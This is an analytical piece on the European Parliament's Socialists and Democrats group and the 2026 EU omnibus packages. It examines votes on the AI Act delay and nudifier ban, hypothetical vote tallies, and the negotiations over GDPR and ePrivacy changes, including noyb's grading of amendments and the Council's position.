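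Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens in the internal market committee, said in Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* that her side had turned an attempt to weaken the rules into a win, "especially for women and children". The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, claimed that the changes help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions.

Both sides have a point, but the supporters never really answered the objection to the delay. The bans protect people from sexual images made without their consent, but they don't help a job applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects in early 2027. The critics' warning about a precedent is harder to judge. The Commission had proposed loosening the GDPR and the AI Act on the same day, so it did not need this deal to encourage it, though an easy success could still make it bolder.

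On the right, the ECR Group also criticised the deal as too cautious, with only limited relief for companies, and disliked giving the Commission more power.

### The vote of 16 June

That view on the right explains most of the fall from 569 votes to 423. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 135 of the 174 abstentions came from PfE, ECR and ESN, whose members had nearly all voted in favour in March.

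In June, the S&D gave the text 13 more votes than in March, partly because more of its members took part. The group was also less united, as nearly 12% of its voting members opposed the text or abstained, up from about 5% in March. Agius Saliba again voted in favour.

*AI Omnibus*, published by the French news site Electron Libre, reported a sharper break, saying that the French Socialists had largely abstained before and went as far as voting against the final deal. At most four of them can have done so, because only four S&D members from any country voted against. Abstention fits the figures better, since 11 S&D members abstained, as did 57 of the 73 French members who voted.

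Vigenin gave the fullest public defence of the S&D's support. In remarks quoted in Duma's *Европейският парламент одобри гаранции за защита на гражданите* (2026), he said the negotiators had protected the Act's main aims and reduced the burden on business without letting simplification weaken European standards. He named the nudifier ban, the literacy requirements and the controls on high-risk systems as achievements. He also expected the new law to give businesses more legal certainty, whereas in November his group had predicted that a delay would do the opposite. He did not mention the delay in the quoted remarks or explain why the group had come to accept it.

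Neither Benifei nor Agius Saliba appears to have explained the change in public. Agius Saliba was still defending the AI Act in a plenary debate in October 2026. The S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance* (2026) states in its notes that in 2026 the group "opposed deregulation disguised as simplification in the AI Omnibus". That is a fair account of the group's work on registration and literacy, but it omits that 114 of the group's members voted for the law containing the delay.

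The Council adopted the text on 29 June, and the EU published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

### Whether the group could have stopped it

The S&D could not have defeated the deal alone. If all 129 of its members who voted on 16 June had opposed it, and everyone else had voted as they did, it would have passed by 309 votes to 182. If every Greens member who voted had also opposed it, it would still have passed, by 274 to 226.

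If Renew had joined the other two groups and all three had been united against the deal, it would have failed, with 217 votes in favour and 294 against. To pass it, the EPP would have needed 78 of the 135 right-wing members who abstained. It might have won them over, perhaps in return for a looser law, but it would have had only weeks before 2 August. Without a deal by then, the original rules would have applied, as the S&D had wanted in November. Renew was never likely to oppose the deal, though, because its own McNamara had co-written Parliament's text.

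The same figures show that the nudifier ban would have passed without the S&D's votes. This weakens one possible defence of the group's vote, that it had to support the delay to save the ban. It could have opposed or abstained in June without changing the law's content.

A better defence of the S&D's vote is that it gave the EPP a reason to keep to later compromises. In March the EPP kept to its compromise with the centre and voted down the right's amendment on the start dates. It would have less reason to do that for a group that negotiates a text and then votes against it, and the S&D still had to negotiate the GDPR changes with the EPP. None of the S&D's leading members has made this argument publicly, but it explains the vote better than the reasons they gave.

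## The GDPR changes: the group's amendments and the negotiations in 2026

The S&D has one of the two rapporteurs on the data omnibus, whereas it had none on the AI text. The rapporteurs are the S&D's Marina Kaljurand of Estonia, for the civil liberties committee, and the EPP's Aura Salla, for the industry committee. The governments agreed on their position in October 2026, but Parliament still had none in early December, so the trilogue could not start. By 7 December Parliament's negotiations were on hold because of conflicts inside the EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a news item by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

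### The two rapporteurs

As a rapporteur, Kaljurand writes the draft that others amend, which gives her more influence than Benifei and Vigenin had over the AI text. But she has to agree on that draft with Salla, whose appointment became public on 11 February. Salla kept the post although Transparency International EU and other watchdogs objected in a letter two weeks later, citing her history of lobbying against EU digital rules for Meta (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, 2026).

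According to Stieffatre, Kaljurand negotiates in the civil liberties committee with Oliver Schenk of the EPP, Irena Joveva of Renew and Markéta Gregorová of the Greens, among others.

### What Kaljurand has argued for

Kaljurand did not sign the November letter, but she agrees with Sippel and the other signatories on its main GDPR demand. She said the omnibus should not amend the definition of personal data, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026).

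She had given a practical reason in March, saying that the Commission's "relative" definition would create more legal uncertainty. Business groups thought the definition would make it easier to keep their data anonymous, as Newman (2026) reports in *EU’s draft digital rules on personal data create uncertainty, lawmaker says*.

The two sides seem to have different companies in mind. Under the proposed definition, a software firm that receives a hospital's coded patient file would gain certainty, but a regulator would have to ask who can identify the patients each time the file was passed on. Keeping the current definition, as Kaljurand proposes, would not remove that difficulty, because under the Court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, whether data is personal already depends partly on who receives it.

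Kaljurand also objected to letting AI systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. At a committee hearing in January, she said this implied that AI handles data more safely than other methods and so "requires less safeguards" (IAPP, *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*). The GDPR would then no longer be technologically neutral, because it would not apply the same rules whatever tool a company uses.

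The objection has some merit. A bank that wanted to check its credit-scoring software for ethnic bias could use data on ethnicity under the new permission, but a bank that wanted to check its human loan officers could not rely on it. However, this supports treating both banks alike, which does not necessarily mean refusing both. Two months after the hearing, most S&D members voted for the AI text, which allowed the use of such data to check software for bias on strict conditions.

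Kaljurand preferred a "fitness check" of the GDPR to the omnibus, according to Digital Watch's *GDPR changes debated as EU seeks balance on data protection rules*. The Commission would first examine how well the existing law works before anyone proposed changes. This fits the November letter's complaint that the Commission was rewriting laws without evidence. By July, however, Kaljurand was criticising the governments for failing to agree on the package and warning that further delay could weaken the legislation. The S&D had planned to reject the package in November 2025, but its rapporteur was now trying to improve it.

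### The draft report and workers' access to their data

The two rapporteurs published a joint draft on 25 June, after negotiations between the two committees. It largely kept the safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Kaljurand still needed other groups' votes to get the joint draft through the committees.

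A study for the European Trade Union Institute shows why those safeguards matter. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how the Commission's amendments might have changed four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. In one, six Uber drivers used the right of access to find out how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose some of this information, as Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

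Under the Commission's text, Uber could have argued that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute and that their requests were therefore abusive. The drivers might have won anyway, because they wanted to know how Uber was using their data to make decisions about them, which is close to the purpose of the GDPR. But they would first have had to defend their motives, which takes time and money that a driver is less likely to have than Uber.

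In another of the cases, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown any meaningful human involvement in three of those decisions. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, with an exception where automation is necessary for a contract. At present, a driver can argue that automation was unnecessary because a human could have decided just as well. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough, so Uber would have had a stronger case.

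The study applies a proposed law to past disputes, so its results are the researchers' predictions of how courts would rule. It still provides some of the evidence missing because the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment.

### The amendments and noyb's grading

Salla and Kaljurand presented their draft on 13 July. By late August, members had proposed more than 1,800 amendments to the data omnibus. The amendments showed that members were divided over the definition of personal data and the future of cookie rules, according to Tar (2026) in *EU lawmakers' digital simplification amendments show divide over privacy*.

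On 12 October noyb published a grading of the more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. *Ranking* explains that noyb counted every change it thought would help or harm privacy. A separate website, GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, gives three counts for each group, which appear to be the amendments that weaken privacy, leave it about the same and strengthen it. The score is the last count minus the first. The final column below divides that score by the number of amendments.

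| Group | Weakening | Neutral | Strengthening | Score | Score per 100 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA | 8 | 47 | 25 | +17 | +21 |
| The Left | 12 | 57 | 24 | +12 | +13 |
| S&D | 25 | 105 | 37 | +12 | +7 |
| Renew | 30 | 58 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| PfE | 49 | 44 | 24 | −25 | −21 |
| ECR | 89 | 71 | 25 | −64 | −35 |
| EPP | 248 | 100 | 24 | −224 | −60 |

The S&D has the same score as The Left but tabled far more amendments. It proposed more amendments that would strengthen privacy than any other group, but also three times as many that would weaken it as the Greens did. About 15% of the S&D's amendments would weaken privacy, according to noyb, compared with 10% for the Greens and 67% for the EPP. The S&D therefore generally favours protecting privacy, but less consistently than the groups to its left.

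The 25 weakening amendments suggest some disagreement within the S&D, though noyb found that almost every member had proposed both weakening and strengthening changes. A roll-call vote on the text will be a better test of unity, but the two lead committees had not held one when the talks stopped.

The scores also give each amendment the same weight, so a new definition of personal data counts no more than a small change to a notice. The site describes its worst-ranked members as trying to lower "current or proposed" protections. A member who wanted to delete the browser settings for cookies that the Commission proposed could therefore lose a point, although current law contains no such settings. noyb ranks "pushback" against the Commission separately, and five of the top ten members in that ranking are from Renew, a group whose overall score is zero.

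noyb is a campaigner against the proposal as well as the grader. It writes that lobby groups took over the process to strip people of their rights, mostly for the benefit of big technology companies. A business federation grading the same amendments would probably call many of the EPP's changes useful simplification. The difference between +12 and −224 is too large to blame on a few generous or harsh grades, but the difference between the S&D and The Left may not be.

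### The Council's position compared with the November letter

The governments reached their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. According to Agence Europe's *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms against European Commission's desire*, the S&D's letter had opposed any reduction in the GDPR's scope or safeguards. The Council's text does not fully meet that demand, but it comes closer than the Commission's proposal did.

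The group's biggest success is that the Council would leave the definition of personal data unchanged, though it is hard to credit the S&D with this. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments had opposed the new definition since February, months before Kaljurand and Salla published their draft. Also in February, the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), "strongly" urged lawmakers not to adopt it. Even EDRi, which wanted Parliament and the governments to reject the whole proposal, called the first Council compromise a "welcome development" in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

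Some critics think the Council has kept the definition in name only. The Council would add rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and have the European Data Protection Board give technical and legal advice on it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the definition stays the same "ostensibly" while the new rules make AI training easier. The effect will depend on the Board's advice. The Board opposed the Commission's definition, so it seems unlikely to introduce the same change through guidance.

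The Commission had met the S&D's main objection on sensitive data before it published its proposal. The Council would still allow companies to use sensitive data for AI training and biometric identity checks, with new safeguards. A developer could therefore keep some health data in a training set, which is hard to reconcile with the group's demand for no weakening at all.

The Council also wants to let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. People could object, and the legal basis would still be Article 6 of the GDPR, which already includes legitimate interest. Rudl considers that basis rather shaky. In *KI*, noyb attacked an earlier leaked plan by the Irish presidency, which chairs the Council's meetings, as "digital expropriation".

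That phrase overstates the change, because a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights under Article 6. The right to object has limits, since someone who doesn't know that one of their old forum posts is in a training set is unlikely to object. The S&D is in a weak position to complain about the change because its November letter did not specifically oppose legitimate interest as a basis for AI training.

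The letter also demanded that people keep the right to request their data for any reason. White does not mention any agreement on this when describing the Council's position. The safeguards in the joint draft are more encouraging for the S&D, but Parliament has not yet adopted them.

The letter had attacked the leaked plan to let companies track people without consent. The Council would keep the ePrivacy Directive's consent rule for cookies but add exceptions for providing a service, measuring a site's audience and keeping a device secure. Rudl expects some cookie banners to disappear and tracking to become somewhat easier.

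The Council also rejected the browser settings. Countries such as Germany and France warned that the settings would harm European business, while the S&D had distrusted them because it feared industry control. People would still have to refuse cookies site by site, but a site could not ask them again for four months. Germany thought three months was enough. It had also wanted the Commission to assess the effects beforehand, one of the few complaints it shares with the S&D.

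The governments also dropped the single EU portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents in favour of national ones. The single portal was one of the simplifications the S&D could most easily have accepted.

### The business objection

Business groups thought the Council had retreated from simplification. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv said in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* (2 June 2026) that an earlier Council draft went in completely the wrong direction. It argued that companies would face more uncertainty, more dependence on non-binding guidance and stricter application of the rules. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (11 June 2026) similarly objected that the Council was giving more power to interpret the GDPR to the same regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

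Moving difficult questions out of the law and into guidance is a poor way to achieve legal certainty. A company cannot rely on the Board's advice as it can on the text of a law, because a court may read the law differently. The S&D also listed legal certainty among its conditions, so it should take this objection seriously.

However, both criticisms are older than the October position, which does help companies that train AI. The business groups' preferred definition would have made things simpler for companies partly by taking some data out of the GDPR, which would have reduced protection however much paperwork it saved. The complaint also extends beyond the GDPR. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that in July industry was calling the EU's whole deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far.

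### The pause in Parliament

In March, national leaders called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026, according to a draft mandate from the Council of the EU (2026). The data omnibus will almost certainly miss that date. In October, Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker* (2026) listed 10 November for a vote on an opinion by the internal market committee, which only advises on this file, but the main negotiations then stopped.

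The pause gives the S&D more time but no additional votes. The EPP, ECR and PfE together proposed about four-fifths of the amendments that noyb graded as weakening privacy, so if the EPP wanted a looser text, it could look for partners on its right, as it did on the sustainability rules. By noyb's count, Schenk, the EPP's negotiator in Kaljurand's committee, signed 52 weakening amendments and no strengthening ones, while Salla signed 43 weakening amendments and 8 strengthening ones.

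Relations between the groups also worsened. On 25 November the S&D and Renew suspended coalition talks with the EPP after it again sided with the far right, as Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026) reports. This dispute was separate from the one inside the EPP that halted work on the omnibus.

If Parliament adopts a looser text with votes from the right, the S&D will have to hope that the governments keep to their positions in the trilogue. The governments would then be defending the group's position on the definition of personal data against Parliament's own negotiators, but they would not be much help on AI training.
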